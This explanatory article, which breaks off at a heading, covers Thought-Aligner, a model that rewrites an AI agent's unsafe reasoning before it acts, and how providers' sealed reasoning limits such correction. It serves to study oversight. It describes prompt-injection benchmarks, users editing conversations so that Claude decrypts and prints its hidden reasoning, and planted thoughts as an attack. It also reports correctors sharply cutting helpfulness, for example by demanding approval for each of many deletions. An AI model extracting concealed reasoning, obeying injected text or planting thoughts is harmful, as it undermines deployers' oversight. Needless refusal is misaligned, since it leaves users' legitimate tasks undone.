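# Correcting the Reasoning of AI Agents When That Reasoning Is Hidden

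## How thought correction works when the reasoning is visible

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses software tools to carry out an instruction, such as booking a trip or tidying a folder. The model makes a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses what to do next. These agents send email, move money and delete files, so their mistakes can do irreversible damage.

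Most AI agents write a short passage of reasoning before each tool call. In thought-level safety correction, a separate model rewrites reasoning that points towards harm, and the agent chooses its action again with the new text in its context. This lets the task continue, whereas a filter would simply block the action. The deployer must be able to read and replace the reasoning, however, and many agents allow neither. Any substitute for those agents has to reproduce something that thought correction does when the reasoning is visible.

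### Thoughts, actions and observations

The loop that most of this work assumes is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced as a way of prompting a language model. In their notation, an agent at step *t* has a context $c_t$, the record of what has happened so far, and picks an action from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of things it can do to its environment. ReAct enlarges that set to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A piece of text from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. Its only effect is on the context, which grows to

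$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought}).$$

Each thought becomes part of the agent's context, and the next action depends on that context. A thought can therefore do harm only through the actions that follow it, and editing a thought changes the input that produces the next action. Yao and colleagues pointed out that a person could correct an agent mid-task by editing its thoughts.

ReAct also provides evidence that thoughts affect what an agent does. It compares PaLM-540B's performance using ReAct prompts with its performance using the same example tasks with the thoughts removed. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks and the best action-only prompt solved 45%. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40.0% and 30.1%. These results are good evidence that agents act better when they write thoughts, but much weaker evidence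 that a given thought is an accurate account of what produced the action next to it, a separate property researchers call faithfulness.

One full record of a task, with the instruction and then every thought, action and observation in order, is a trajectory.

### A clinic's shared drive

Suppose a clinic tells its agent to clear files older than two years from a shared drive. The agent can list files, delete files and look up legal holds in the clinic's register. A legal hold is a duty to keep records because of a lawsuit or an investigation. Of the 1,200 files older than two years, 40 are under a legal hold. The instruction does not mention holds, and the file listing does not show them.

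The agent lists the old files, sees 1,200 of them and writes that it will now delete them all. It has failed to look something up, though nobody has attacked it or asked it for anything improper. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *AGENT-SAFETYBENCH*, count this among ten common ways agents fail: calling a tool before gathering information that other tools could have supplied. The 16 agents they tested, all built on models from 2024 or earlier, behaved safely in an average of 27% of the cases marked with that failure.

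### The corrector in the loop

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Pan and Yang, 2025) introduces Thought-Aligner, a system designed to catch such a thought before it turns into a tool call. The version revised for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses more training data and tests newer models. Thought-Aligner adds one component, a small language model called the corrector, and does not change the base agent (the agent it is meant to make safer).

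At step *i* the base agent writes a thought $T_i$. The corrector, $\pi_\phi$, takes in the user's instruction $I$, the history $h_{i-1}$ and the current thought, and returns a thought of its own:

$$T_i^{\text{aligned}} = \pi_\phi(I, h_{i-1}, T_i)$$

The history here holds the earlier thoughts and observations but leaves out the actions, so the corrector has to work out what the agent did from what it said and what came back. The base agent, $\pi_\theta$, then draws a new action from the whole trajectory so far with the corrected thought in last place:

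$$A_i' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I, T_0, A_0, O_0, \ldots, T_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, O_{i-1}, T_i^{\text{aligned}})$$

This redrawing of the action is regeneration. As a loop:

```
history = empty
repeat:
    thought = base_agent.think(instruction, history)
    safe_thought = corrector(instruction,
                             thoughts and observations in history,
                             thought)
    action = base_agent.act(instruction, history, safe_thought)
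    if action is a final answer: return it
    observation = run(action)
    add (safe_thought, action, observation) to history
```

If the base agent produces a thought and an action in a single output, as many do, the software holds back the draft action and uses the regenerated one.

Every thought goes through the corrector, and no step labels thoughts as safe or unsafe. Training is supposed to ensure that safe thoughts come out almost unaltered. The corrected thought stays in the context for every later step, and Jiang and colleagues stress that it can steer those steps even when the correction leaves the immediate action unchanged.

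In the clinic, the exchange between corrector and agent might run like this:

| Point in the loop | Text or tool call |
|---|---|
| Unsafe thought | "All 1,200 files are more than two years old, so I will delete them now." |
| Action it would lead to | `delete_files(all 1,200)` |
| Corrected thought | "All 1,200 files are more than two years old. Some may be under a legal hold, so I will check the register before I delete anything." |
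| New action | `list_legal_holds(drive="shared")` |
| Observation | 40 of the 1,200 files are on hold |
| Next thought, returned unchanged | "I will delete the 1,160 files that are not on hold and report the other 40." |
| Next action | `delete_files(the 1,160)` |

The corrector had no information about the 40 files, because it has no access to the register and calls no tools. It supplied only the general point that old clinical records may be under a hold, and the base agent checked the register with tools it already had. This division of labour is why a small model can supervise a much larger one. It is also a weakness, because an agent that couldn't read the register would have had to stop and ask after the same correction, leaving the clinic's task unfinished.

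WhitzardAgent's *Thought-Aligner Model Card* describes a simple interface for the released 7-billion-parameter corrector, which is licensed only for non-commercial use. The model is prompted to edit an instruction and a thought to make the pair "more helpful and harmless". The instruction field contains everything that happened earlier as text, with tags around each thought and observation. In one sample input, a user wants project documents updated and free of errors before clients see them. The agent has archived old files and fixed flagged ones, and its current thought is to email the results straight to all clients.

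### Training an editor that leaves safe thoughts alone

A corrector can fail by missing an unsafe thought or by changing a safe one. Because it handles every thought in every task, a tendency to change safe thoughts would be a serious problem. The training data takes both kinds of failure into account.

Jiang and colleagues first had language models write instructions in ten risk areas, among them privacy, finance, physical safety, cybersecurity, law and data integrity. Much like the clinic's request, each instruction had to have a legitimate purpose and at least one vague element, such as an unspecified target account. The same models then simulated whole ReAct trajectories for these instructions, labelled every thought safe or unsafe, and wrote an explanation and a corrected version for each unsafe one. At least two people reviewed each trajectory, fixing clear labelling errors and reworking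 or regenerating unrealistic steps.

The first version of the paper used one model, DeepSeek-R1, for 5,000 instructions. The revision used four models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4) and had more than 20,000 instructions and as many trajectories.

Out of these came two sets of examples:

- About 33,000 pairs in which the input is a safe thought, with its instruction and history, and the target output is the same thought, word for word.
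- About 41,000 pairs in which the input is an unsafe thought and the target is its correction, which changes as little as possible.

(The first version had 14,216 and 11,901.) Training starts from Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model, in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and runs through the copying pairs before it moves on to the correcting pairs. The objective that Jiang and colleagues give is the same throughout:

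$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(T_i^{\text{safe}} \mid I, h_{i-1}, T_i)\right]$$

Training with this formula adjusts the corrector's parameters $\phi$ to make the approved thought as probable as possible, given the instruction, the history and the thought that the agent wrote. During the copying stage, $T_i^{\text{safe}}$ is $T_i$ itself. The formula is ordinary supervised training, with no term that pushes down the probability of the unsafe thought. Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure as contrastive learning, but the contrast is in the data.

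The model learns to copy before it learns to correct because copying is the sensible default for an editor. Once it can reproduce its input, it can learn the small changes that the correcting pairs reward. A model trained only on corrections would see only inputs that need changing, and might well learn to change every input. The chosen order also has a risk, because all 41,000 examples in the correcting stage require a change, and the model could lose the habit of leaving a thought alone.

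Jiang and colleagues tested the schedule with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what the part contributes. They compared the two stages with a single stage that mixed both kinds of pair. This comparison is evidence about whether to separate copying from correcting. They did not try the two stages in reverse, so the argument for putting copying first still rests on reasoning like that above.

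A check in the paper's first version calls for similar caution. Jiang and colleagues ran the corrector on 1,000 held-out unsafe thoughts and plotted the meanings of its outputs alongside those of DeepSeek-R1's corrections. The two sets of points lay close together, while the outputs of the untrained Qwen models lay elsewhere. This suggests that the corrector successfully imitates DeepSeek-R1, but finding out whether agents then behave more safely requires tests in which agents act.

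### ToolEmu and Agent-SafetyBench

The main results come from two such tests, and they differ in how much of the test is itself a language model.

ToolEmu has 144 hand-curated cases in 36 environments, covering nine kinds of risk such as financial loss and breach of privacy. When the agent calls a tool, a language model called the emulator reads the tool's description and invents a plausible result, because none of the tools exist. After the agent finishes, another language model, the evaluator, reads the trajectory and scores it from 0 to 3 for safety and again for helpfulness, meaning how well the agent carried out the instruction. A safety score of 3 means certainly no risk, and 2 means a possible mild risk. The safety rate is the share of trajectories that score 2 or more, and the helpfulness rate is calculated the same way. With only 144 cases, one different result changes a rate by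 0.7 percentage points.

Agent-SafetyBench is larger and more reliable. Zhang and colleagues wrote its 349 environments in Python, so a program returns the result of each tool call. The benchmark has 2,000 test cases, 250 for each of eight categories of harm, including data leaks, property loss, the spread of unsafe information, physical harm and lawbreaking. Only the scoring uses a language model. Zhang and colleagues first tried GPT-4o as the judge, but it agreed with human labels on only 75.5% of 200 sampled records. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 human-labelled records, which raised agreement to 91.5%.

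With that scorer, none of the 16 agents reached a safety score of 60%. Describing the ten failure modes in the prompt helped the stronger agents somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 70% even with detailed descriptions and examples. Thought-Aligner is based on the assumption that a specific reminder, placed in the agent's own reasoning as it decides what to do, helps more than these general warnings.

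### What happened to safety

Thought-Aligner has a much larger effect on Agent-SafetyBench. Jiang and colleagues tested six base models with no defence, with Thought-Aligner, and with four other guardrails: Self-Reflection; GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, which work from explicit rules or generated code; and Athena, in which a strong critic model reviews the agent's steps using past examples. The table gives the share of all 2,000 cases that the scorer judged safe for three of the six models.

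| Safe trajectories, % | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.7 | 45.5 | 30.7 |
| Self-Reflection | 70.0 | 70.9 | 50.9 |
| GuardAgent | 70.7 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 74.8 | 64.3 | 45.7 |
| Athena | 77.0 | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| Thought-Aligner, 1.5B | 84.9 | 87.8 | 84.7 |
| Thought-Aligner, 7B | 85.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 |

Without a defence (top row), the three agents are 24 points apart, but with the 7B corrector (bottom row) they are within 4 points of each other. The level of safety therefore seems to depend mostly on the corrector, as one would expect if these agents act on the thought in their context. The small corrector does almost as well as the large one, so what it has learned does not require a large model. The same table shows o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, going from 64.6% to 86.9%, but that result needs separate treatment because of how o3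 handles its reasoning.

Llama-3.3-70B gained the most of the six models, 54 points, even though it did not help write the training data. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both did, so this result suggests that the gains do not depend on similarity to the models that wrote the data.

Some results are less even than the totals. In the category of spreading unsafe information, where an agent typically posts or emails something without checking it, the 7B corrector raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 34.6% to 92.7%, but GPT-4.1's only from 20.5% to 51.0%. ShieldAgent did better there with GPT-4.1, at 61.8%. The corrector and its training were the same for both agents, so the difference must come from what GPT-4.1 writes as a thought or from what it does with the corrected thought, which a base agent can treat as advice and not follow.

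On ToolEmu, both sizes of corrector had higher safety rates than every other defence for each of the six models. In the first version of the paper, which used older models, the 7B corrector raised the safety rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 58% to 96% and that of Llama-3-70B from 46% to 95%. With Athena, the rates were 86% and 80%.

*Think Twice Before You Act* reports, in the abstract of its ICML version, an average rise in behavioural safety from about 50% to around 90%, roughly 23% above the best existing guardrails. On Agent-SafetyBench as a whole, however, the highest score among the six models is 88.3%. Jiang and colleagues also count the undefended agent as a baseline when they state gains relative to all baselines. On Agent-SafetyBench, the 7B corrector is about 17 points ahead of the average of the four actual guardrails, and about 21 points ahead if the average includes the undefended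 agent. Its lead over the strongest guardrail for each model is 8 points for GPT-4.1, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The language model that assigns these scores has an error rate of 8.5%, which cannot produce a gain of 30 to 54 points by chance but could easily account for the 5-point gap between Thought-Aligner and Athena on Claude Sonnet 4. The scorer and the 7B corrector are both derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they may share blind spots, and a scorer from another family would be a useful check. The ToolEmu results are weaker evidence still, because a language model both simulates the environment and judges what happened in it. The emulator can, for instance, return a convenient answer to a safety check when a real system would have returned an error message.

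The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because for some settings the main results table gives a different number from two later tables, including the one for the training ablation. These differences do not undermine the overall result, but they are a reason not to rely on a gap of a point or two.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that most earlier tests of agent safety rely on simulated environments, narrow tasks or unrealistic tools. The safety gains reported for WhitzardAgent in a real deployment on the agent platform OpenClaw would address part of this criticism, but the report comes from the system's own developers.

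### What it costs in helpfulness

An agent that never acts is perfectly safe, so a safety rate means little without a helpfulness rate. The comparison also depends heavily on the baseline.

According to the ICML abstract, Thought-Aligner improves helpfulness by about 5%. As with safety, this is an average gain over a mixed group of baselines, so a deployer cannot tell from it whether the agent will finish more or fewer tasks than it does today. On ToolEmu, Jiang and colleagues describe Thought-Aligner's helpfulness on the six newer models as competitive with that of the other guardrails and often better. In the first version of the paper, they also compared it with no defence at all, and helpfulness fell for every model. With the 7B corrector, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 58% to 53%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 48% to 35%, Llama-3-70B from 52% to 36%, and the small Mistral-7B from 64% to 29%. Helpfulness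 with Athena was lower in all four cases, at 48%, 28%, 34% and 23%, but the loss with Thought-Aligner was still considerable.

Results on prompt injection make the cost clearer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test this, and in both the user's own request is legitimate, so lost helpfulness is a real loss. For Llama-3.3-70B, Jiang and colleagues report:

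| Llama-3.3-70B, % | AgentDojo: safe | AgentDojo: helpful | InjecAgent: safe | InjecAgent: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.4 | 77.7 | 32.1 | 85.4 |
| Self-Reflection | 92.7 | 46.9 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| GuardAgent | 88.5 | 47.9 | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 83.1 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 88.9 |
| Athena | 92.0 | 45.8 | 59.2 | 74.2 |
| Thought-Aligner, 1.5B | 92.9 | 45.7 | 94.3 | 85.1 |
| Thought-Aligner, 7B | 93.0 | 31.6 | 95.0 | 78.9 |

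On InjecAgent the small corrector comes close to a free lunch: safety nearly triples and helpfulness stays where it was. On AgentDojo, the 7B corrector cuts helpfulness from 77.7% to 31.6%, lower than any other defence, for a safety rate that Self-Reflection almost matches at 46.9% helpfulness. A deployer whose main fear is injected instructions would have no good reason to pick the larger corrector on these numbers. (On AgentHarm, a test made of malicious requests, helpfulness for the same model drops from 84.0% to 30.0%, but there a drop is largely what one wants.)

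Jiang and colleagues explain the loss in helpfulness by saying that safety and permission checks can interrupt a task. In the clinic example, checking the hold register takes one more tool call, and the job still gets done. But if the agent couldn't access the register, or if the corrector insisted on written approval for each of 1,160 deletions, the drive would stay full. Some of the measured loss is presumably caution that a careful person would also show, and some is needless, but a helpfulness rate alone doesn't separate the two.

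### Where the method stops

Thought-Aligner does not depend on which model the base agent runs on, and Jiang and colleagues argue that it applies widely because most popular agent frameworks include written thoughts. However, both equations need that text. The corrector takes $T_i$ as its input, so the deployer must be able to read the thought. Regeneration puts $T_i^{\text{aligned}}$ into the context in place of the original, so the deployer must also be able to replace the thought for the correction to take effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may not be directly applicable to systems that do not produce such thought records".

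## Finding out what an agent reveals and what can be changed

A deployer needs permission to pause the agent as well as to read and replace its thought, because correcting the thought is useless after the agent has deleted the files. The available permissions vary between agents, and a deployer can check for each one with a few test requests.

### Read, pause, replace

Permission to read means that the deployer's software receives the text in which the agent reasoned. Many interfaces return a summary that looks like reasoning, so receiving text is weak evidence that it is the original reasoning. Comparing the text's length with the amount of reasoning the provider reports is a better test. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) with each response. If that number is 4,000 and the deployer can see only a hundred words, the deployer has a summary.

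Permission to pause means the deployer can hold an action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. Most programming interfaces already allow this, since the model only requests a tool call and the deployer's own code runs it. Tools that run on the provider's servers, such as a built-in web search, are an exception because they may finish before the deployer sees the request. The deployer can test for this permission by telling the agent to delete a file in a test folder, holding the call, and checking whether the file is still there.

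Permission to replace means that the agent chooses its action with the corrected thought in its context and without the original. This permission is the hardest to check because an interface that receives an edited thought may use it, reject the request with an error, drop the thought, or ignore the edit. Errors are obvious, and both OpenAI and Anthropic can list dropped reasoning in a response field named `input_transformations`, but nothing in the response shows that an edit was ignored. To detect an ignored edit, a deployer can use a harmless marker. Suppose the agent's thought is to open the first of two identical test folders, and the deployer changes the thought to name the second. If the agent's choice never follows the edit over many runs, either the new text isn't reaching the model or it doesn't affect the model's choice.

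Most agents fall into one of four cases:

| Case | Read | Pause | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted model with editable reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed model behind a programming interface | A summary or nothing | Yes, for tools the deployer runs | No |
| Finished agent product | Actions only | Only if the product or its surroundings allow it | No |
| System that reasons without words | Little or no text exists | Depends on the controller | No text to replace |

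### A self-hosted model

A deployer who runs the model on its own machines controls every input token and sees every output token. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 with weights anyone can download. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who build a chat interface for the model to return the raw reasoning by default, in a message property named `reasoning`. OpenAI adds that its own hosted models will not offer this for the time being, so a deployer's access to raw reasoning can differ even between two models from the same company.

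There are two ways to return a corrected thought to such a model.

With **replacement between calls**, the software lets the model finish, changes the thought in the stored history, discards the draft action and calls the model again. This works with any interface that accepts the history as editable text. But the model may write another thought before it acts, and that thought has to go through the corrector too.

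With **pre-filling**, the software supplies the corrected thought as the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In the clinic, the reply would begin "Some may be under a legal hold, so I will check the register before I delete anything", and the model would normally call `list_legal_holds` next. This matches Jiang and colleagues' equation more closely, because the action in that equation comes directly after the corrected thought.

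Both work on a self-hosted model. However, the serving software uses a template to turn the stored conversation into a single sequence of tokens, and some templates omit reasoning from earlier turns. Such a template would drop the correction without raising an error, so the deployer should print the exact text that the model receives and check that it contains the corrected thought.

The method also extends to agents that work through a screen. In *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a corrector that takes in the current screenshot, the agent's thought and the history. The agent then chooses a new action. They report that the unsafe rate fell from 66.5% to 13.0% on UI-TARS, an agent system from ByteDance.

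### A closed model that summarises or seals its reasoning

Developers use most of the strongest models through an API, which takes requests from their software and returns responses, while the model itself stays with the provider. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all adopted or kept much the same arrangement for reasoning. The developer gets an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which only the provider can open, and at most a readable summary. The developer's software sends the encrypted copy back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

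| | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | Google, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can read | A summary, on request; never the raw reasoning | A summary or an empty block; never the raw reasoning | An optional summary, which may be empty (May 2026) |
| Form of the sealed reasoning | Encrypted reasoning items | Encrypted copy in a `signature` field | Encrypted "thought signature" |
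| May the developer edit it? | No | No | No |
| May the developer start the reply? | Not established | Not on Claude 4.6 or later; on earlier models, only with thinking off | Not established |

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", and no setting makes the raw text available. On Claude 5 and later models, the block is empty unless the developer requests a summary. Another model writes that summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. During a tool-use task, the developer must send each block back complete and unmodified. If the developer types a corrected thought into an empty block, the server ignores the text and decrypts the original reasoning from the block's signature. A developer therefore can't correct the model's reasoning by editing the block.

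Pre-filling is also unavailable. In January 2026, *Extended thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service AWS, already ruled it out for Claude whenever thinking was on. By November, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.6 onwards rejected pre-filled replies even with thinking off.

A newer restriction covers the conversation around the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article as it stood on 1 December 2026, says the API now checks whether the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the earlier messages still match those that produced a thinking block. If they don't, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026. The developer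 version of *Preserved thinking*, dated 1 September 2026, says older accounts can try the check on Fable 5.1 before it applies to them by setting the field `prefix_mismatch_behavior` in a request.

Even if a thought appears in the model's visible reply, a deployer who edits it several steps later invalidates every thinking block after it. Editing the newest message avoids this because no later blocks exist yet, but the deployer must then keep the edited wording in the history permanently.

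OpenAI has a similar rule. As of 22 November 2026, its API for GPT-6.2 and later models removes a reasoning item if the developer inserts or edits anything before it, such as by rewriting an old tool result. Deleting a whole earlier item does not by itself trigger the removal, whereas Anthropic counts deleting an earlier message as a change.

Google's rules, at least in their June version, focus on tool calls. Google's *Thought Signatures* covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, so a deployer using a later Gemini model would need to check whether the rules still apply. With Gemini 3, a request fails unless the first tool call in each step of the current turn carries its signature. Google only recommends signatures on ordinary text. For tool calls that Gemini did not generate, such as calls carried over from another model, the developer may attach a placeholder such as `skip_thought_signature_validator`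 to make the API skip the check, though Google strongly discourages this. The placeholder would let a deployer put a safer tool call into the record, but not rewrite the reasoning behind the original call. Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"), a Japanese-language guide from May 2026, describes each step of thought as a signature that is always present and a readable summary that may be empty.

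The table leaves two cells open because neither OpenAI's examples nor Google's rules on signatures establish whether a developer can start the model's reply. OpenAI's examples do show developers supplying assistant messages, but these are finished messages followed by a new user message. A deployer can test this by sending a request that ends with half a sentence from the assistant and seeing whether the model completes it. Even if it does, this would not amount to replacing the model's reasoning, because the model may reason in private before it continues the visible sentence.

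**Turning the hidden reasoning off** is the only real way to avoid these problems. The agent then writes its thoughts in the visible reply, as in ReAct, and the deployer can read and replace them between calls. As of late November 2026, Anthropic allowed this on Claude Sonnet 5, and on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort settings. It did not allow it on Opus 5.5 or on any Fable or Mythos model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also rejected requests for no reasoning. The option is therefore missing on many of the most capable models. Where it is available, it has a drawback, since Anthropic describes thinking as improving performance on long agentic tasks, which are the tasks at issue here.

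A deployer who can't turn the reasoning off can still add text. If the clinic's agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 and asks to delete all 1,200 files, the clinic's software can hold the call, return the result "not run", and append a message about legal holds. Anthropic permits new messages at the end of the conversation, as long as any system message comes after the tool result. The original reasoning stays where it was, and the agent receives the correction as an instruction or advice.

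### Why editing a proxy can leave the action unchanged

A proxy thought is a readable text that stands in for reasoning the deployer cannot access, such as a summary, a status line or a thought written for the reader's benefit. The deployer can run the corrector on the proxy instead, but this does not always have the same result as correcting the hidden reasoning, and a short argument shows when it fails.

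Let $h$ be the history that the agent has in front of it, $R$ its hidden reasoning, $P$ the proxy and $A$ the action. The agent first reasons, then the proxy appears, then the agent acts:

$$R \sim p(R \mid h), \qquad P \sim p(P \mid h, R), \qquad A \sim p(A \mid h, R, P)$$

A corrector now changes $P$ to a safer text, $P'$. If nothing else changes, the new action comes from

$$A' \sim p(A \mid h, R, P').$$

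$R$ remains in the agent's context. If $R$ contains the decision to delete all 1,200 files, that uncorrected plan conflicts with the corrected proxy, which is also in the context.

It can be worse than that. Suppose that the action does not depend on the proxy once the history and the hidden reasoning are fixed, which in symbols is $A \perp P \mid h, R$. Then

$$p(A \mid h, R, P') = p(A \mid h, R) = p(A \mid h, R, P),$$

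and the edit does nothing at all. (Strictly, the condition has to hold when somebody changes $P$ from outside. A corrector may well write a text that the agent would never have produced alongside that $R$, so records of unedited runs can't establish it.)

For Claude's summaries, this independence follows from how Anthropic built the interface. A different model writes the summary after the reasoning is finished, and the summary never enters the reasoning model's context. A proxy that the agent writes for itself may have some influence, because it does enter the agent's context.

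Proxies can still be useful for monitoring. $P$ and $A$ both depend on $R$, so a good summary can predict the action very well even if it has no effect on the action. A deployer might watch a summary for months, find that it matches what the agent does, and wrongly conclude that editing it would change the agent's behaviour.

Ordinary thought correction avoids this problem by assuming that $R$ is empty, or at least that everything important in it also appears in the visible thought. Under this assumption, the action depends only on $h$ and the visible thought, so replacing the thought replaces all the reasoning.

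A partial escape remains when $R$ is not empty. The deployer can add $P'$ to the history and have the agent reason again from the start. The new reasoning $R'$ then comes after the correction, and the chance of an unsafe action is

$$\Pr(A' \text{ unsafe}) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid h, P') \, \Pr(A' \text{ unsafe} \mid h, P', r).$$

The sum covers everything the agent might think after seeing $P'$. The correction helps to the extent that it makes safer reasoning more likely, or makes the agent act more safely after a given kind of reasoning. The agent can also consider the correction and reject it in reasoning that nobody can see. If the software also sends back the old sealed reasoning, as the providers require in the middle of a tool-use task, $R$ is added to $h$ and $P'$ on the right-hand side and may contain arguments for the original plan.

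This probably explains how Thought-Aligner could raise the safety of o3. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users saw only summaries of o3's reasoning. Jiang and colleagues therefore presumably corrected a thought that o3 wrote in its visible reply, and o3 could reason again with the corrected text in its context. Experiments are needed to measure how much such edits change actions in general.

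### Why providers seal reasoning

The main reason providers now give is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In December 2026, Anthropic described campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract the abilities of advanced models, especially their thinking, without permission. Encryption alone did not stop this, because a user could edit the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check on earlier messages was added for this reason. Anthropic is worried partly about safety, since a model trained this way may gain abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Preventing distillation is also plainly in its commercial interest. In November 2026, OpenAI also described removing reasoning items as one of its safeguards against distillation.

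Anthropic also gives privacy as a reason. Thinking blocks can contain private information, and on four of its newest models a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, which makes a leaked transcript less likely to expose the reasoning inside. Anthropic's older explanation, in *Extended thinking* (August 2025), presents signed blocks as part of letting Claude work through problems "with minimal internal restrictions" while maintaining safety standards.

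The Anthropic guide of September 2026 gives the reason most relevant to thought correction, which is that the check prevents anyone from replaying reasoning produced under one set of instructions under another, possibly hostile, set. The interface can't distinguish a corrector from an attacker, so anyone allowed to replace a dangerous thought with a safe one could also do the reverse. A planted thought could be a very effective attack on an agent that trusts its own reasoning.

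Opening up an agent's reasoning could let a deployer catch errors before they do damage. In their MirrorGuard paper, Zhang and colleagues call the thought the most informative stage of the agent's loop, because risky intentions often appear there before the agent has done anything irreversible. The deployer also has to answer for any damage. If the agent deletes 40 files under a legal hold, the clinic has to explain this to a court without being able to produce the reasoning that led to the deletion. Anthropic accepts that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and offers substitutes for several of them, but these let a developer add instructions or change tools, not edit the reasoning.

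The distillation argument is a strong reason not to hand out raw reasoning in bulk, but a much weaker reason not to correct it. A provider could run a corrector on its own servers, where the reasoning is readable, and return only the resulting action. This would correct unsafe thoughts while keeping the reasoning secret. However, the deployer would have to trust a corrector that it couldn't inspect, from the same company that built the agent.

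### A finished product that shows only its actions

With a finished agent product, the deployer doesn't call the model. The vendor has built the loop that calls it, and the deployer sees the results on a screen. The clearest example is computer-use agents, which operate a computer as a person would, through commands such as "click at this point" or "type this text". It's hard to tell what the agent intended from a log of these commands. A click at certain coordinates might open a folder or confirm the deletion of everything in it, and only the screenshot from that moment would show which.

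Some products display a line of text at each step, which a deployer could easily mistake for a thought. As of November 2026, Anthropic offered developers a display setting that hides the reasoning and shows short progress updates, which some Claude models write for the person watching. The displayed text is a summary of the update, so it is two steps away from the reasoning.

Replacement and pre-filling are impossible here, because each requires the deployer to assemble the model's input. Pausing the agent before it acts may still be possible. Some products ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, and a deployer should test on dummy data whether that request comes every time and whether refusing it stops the action. If the product doesn't pause reliably, the deployer has to build the pause into the agent's environment. A computer-use agent has all the rights of the user whose account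 it works in, so the clinic could give it an account that can mark files for deletion but not delete them. A program or a person would then review the marked files before any are deleted.

Pausing alone only lets a deployer block actions. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of defence as a rule under which a monitor looks at the action and the current screen, then either allows the action or outputs STOP. They object that one false alarm or one refused sub-step can make the whole task fail. The deployer can lessen this problem by giving the product a new instruction after the stop, which is again advice.

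### Reasoning without words

In the cases so far, the reasoning exists as text that somebody withholds, but some systems produce no such text. A latent-reasoning model passes its intermediate results from one step to the next as long lists of numbers and turns them into words only at the end, if at all. A vision-language-action model, which controls a robot, turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands, often without writing anything in between.

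Running such a model on one's own machines doesn't help much. The deployer can record and change every number, so it technically has permission to read and to replace, but a corrector that takes in a sentence and returns a better one has no sentence to work on. In the terms of the argument above, $R$ is now a set of numbers, and any $P$ in words must come from a separate process that may not describe $R$ accurately. Pre-filling a sentence doesn't help either if the model doesn't produce its action by continuing a text. Pausing is also harder with robots than with agents that edit files, because an arm that stops halfway through moving a pan of boiling water may not be in a safe state while the corrector works.

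Many systems lie between these extremes. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that listen, speak and act, compares designs by what an observer can see. An older voice system chains together separate parts that recognise speech, decide what to do and speak. The parts pass text or structured data to one another, so a deployer can find out where an error arose. Newer models process sound directly and may plan and use tools inside the same network. They keep information that a transcript would lose, such as tone of voice, but their decisions are less visible. Moshi, a model that can listen while it speaks, produces an internal stream of text alongside the sound. Xu and colleagues judge that this gives some extra visibility but leaves part of the path to an action hidden. Correcting that text would be another edit to $P$, with an unknown amount of $R$ left over.

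Voice also changes where the pause has to go. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored state, a plan or a request that the system can execute. A system that interprets speech as it arrives can reach this point before the speaker has finished. Someone at the clinic might say "delete the old files, except the ones for the Harris case", and the agent might have the full deletion ready before it hears "except". A pause just before the tool call would still protect the files, but it would not remove the wrong interpretation from the agent's memory or existing plans. To keep the error out of those, a deployer would have to pause the agent before the commitment boundary.

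## Obtaining a proxy for hidden reasoning

A deployer who can't read an agent's reasoning can get a substitute text in four ways. The agent can state a thought in a required field. The provider can return a summary. A second model can infer what the agent is trying to do from its actions. Anyone who holds the model's weights can turn some of its internal activity into words. These methods differ widely in the access they need and in how they fail.

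### A thought in a required field

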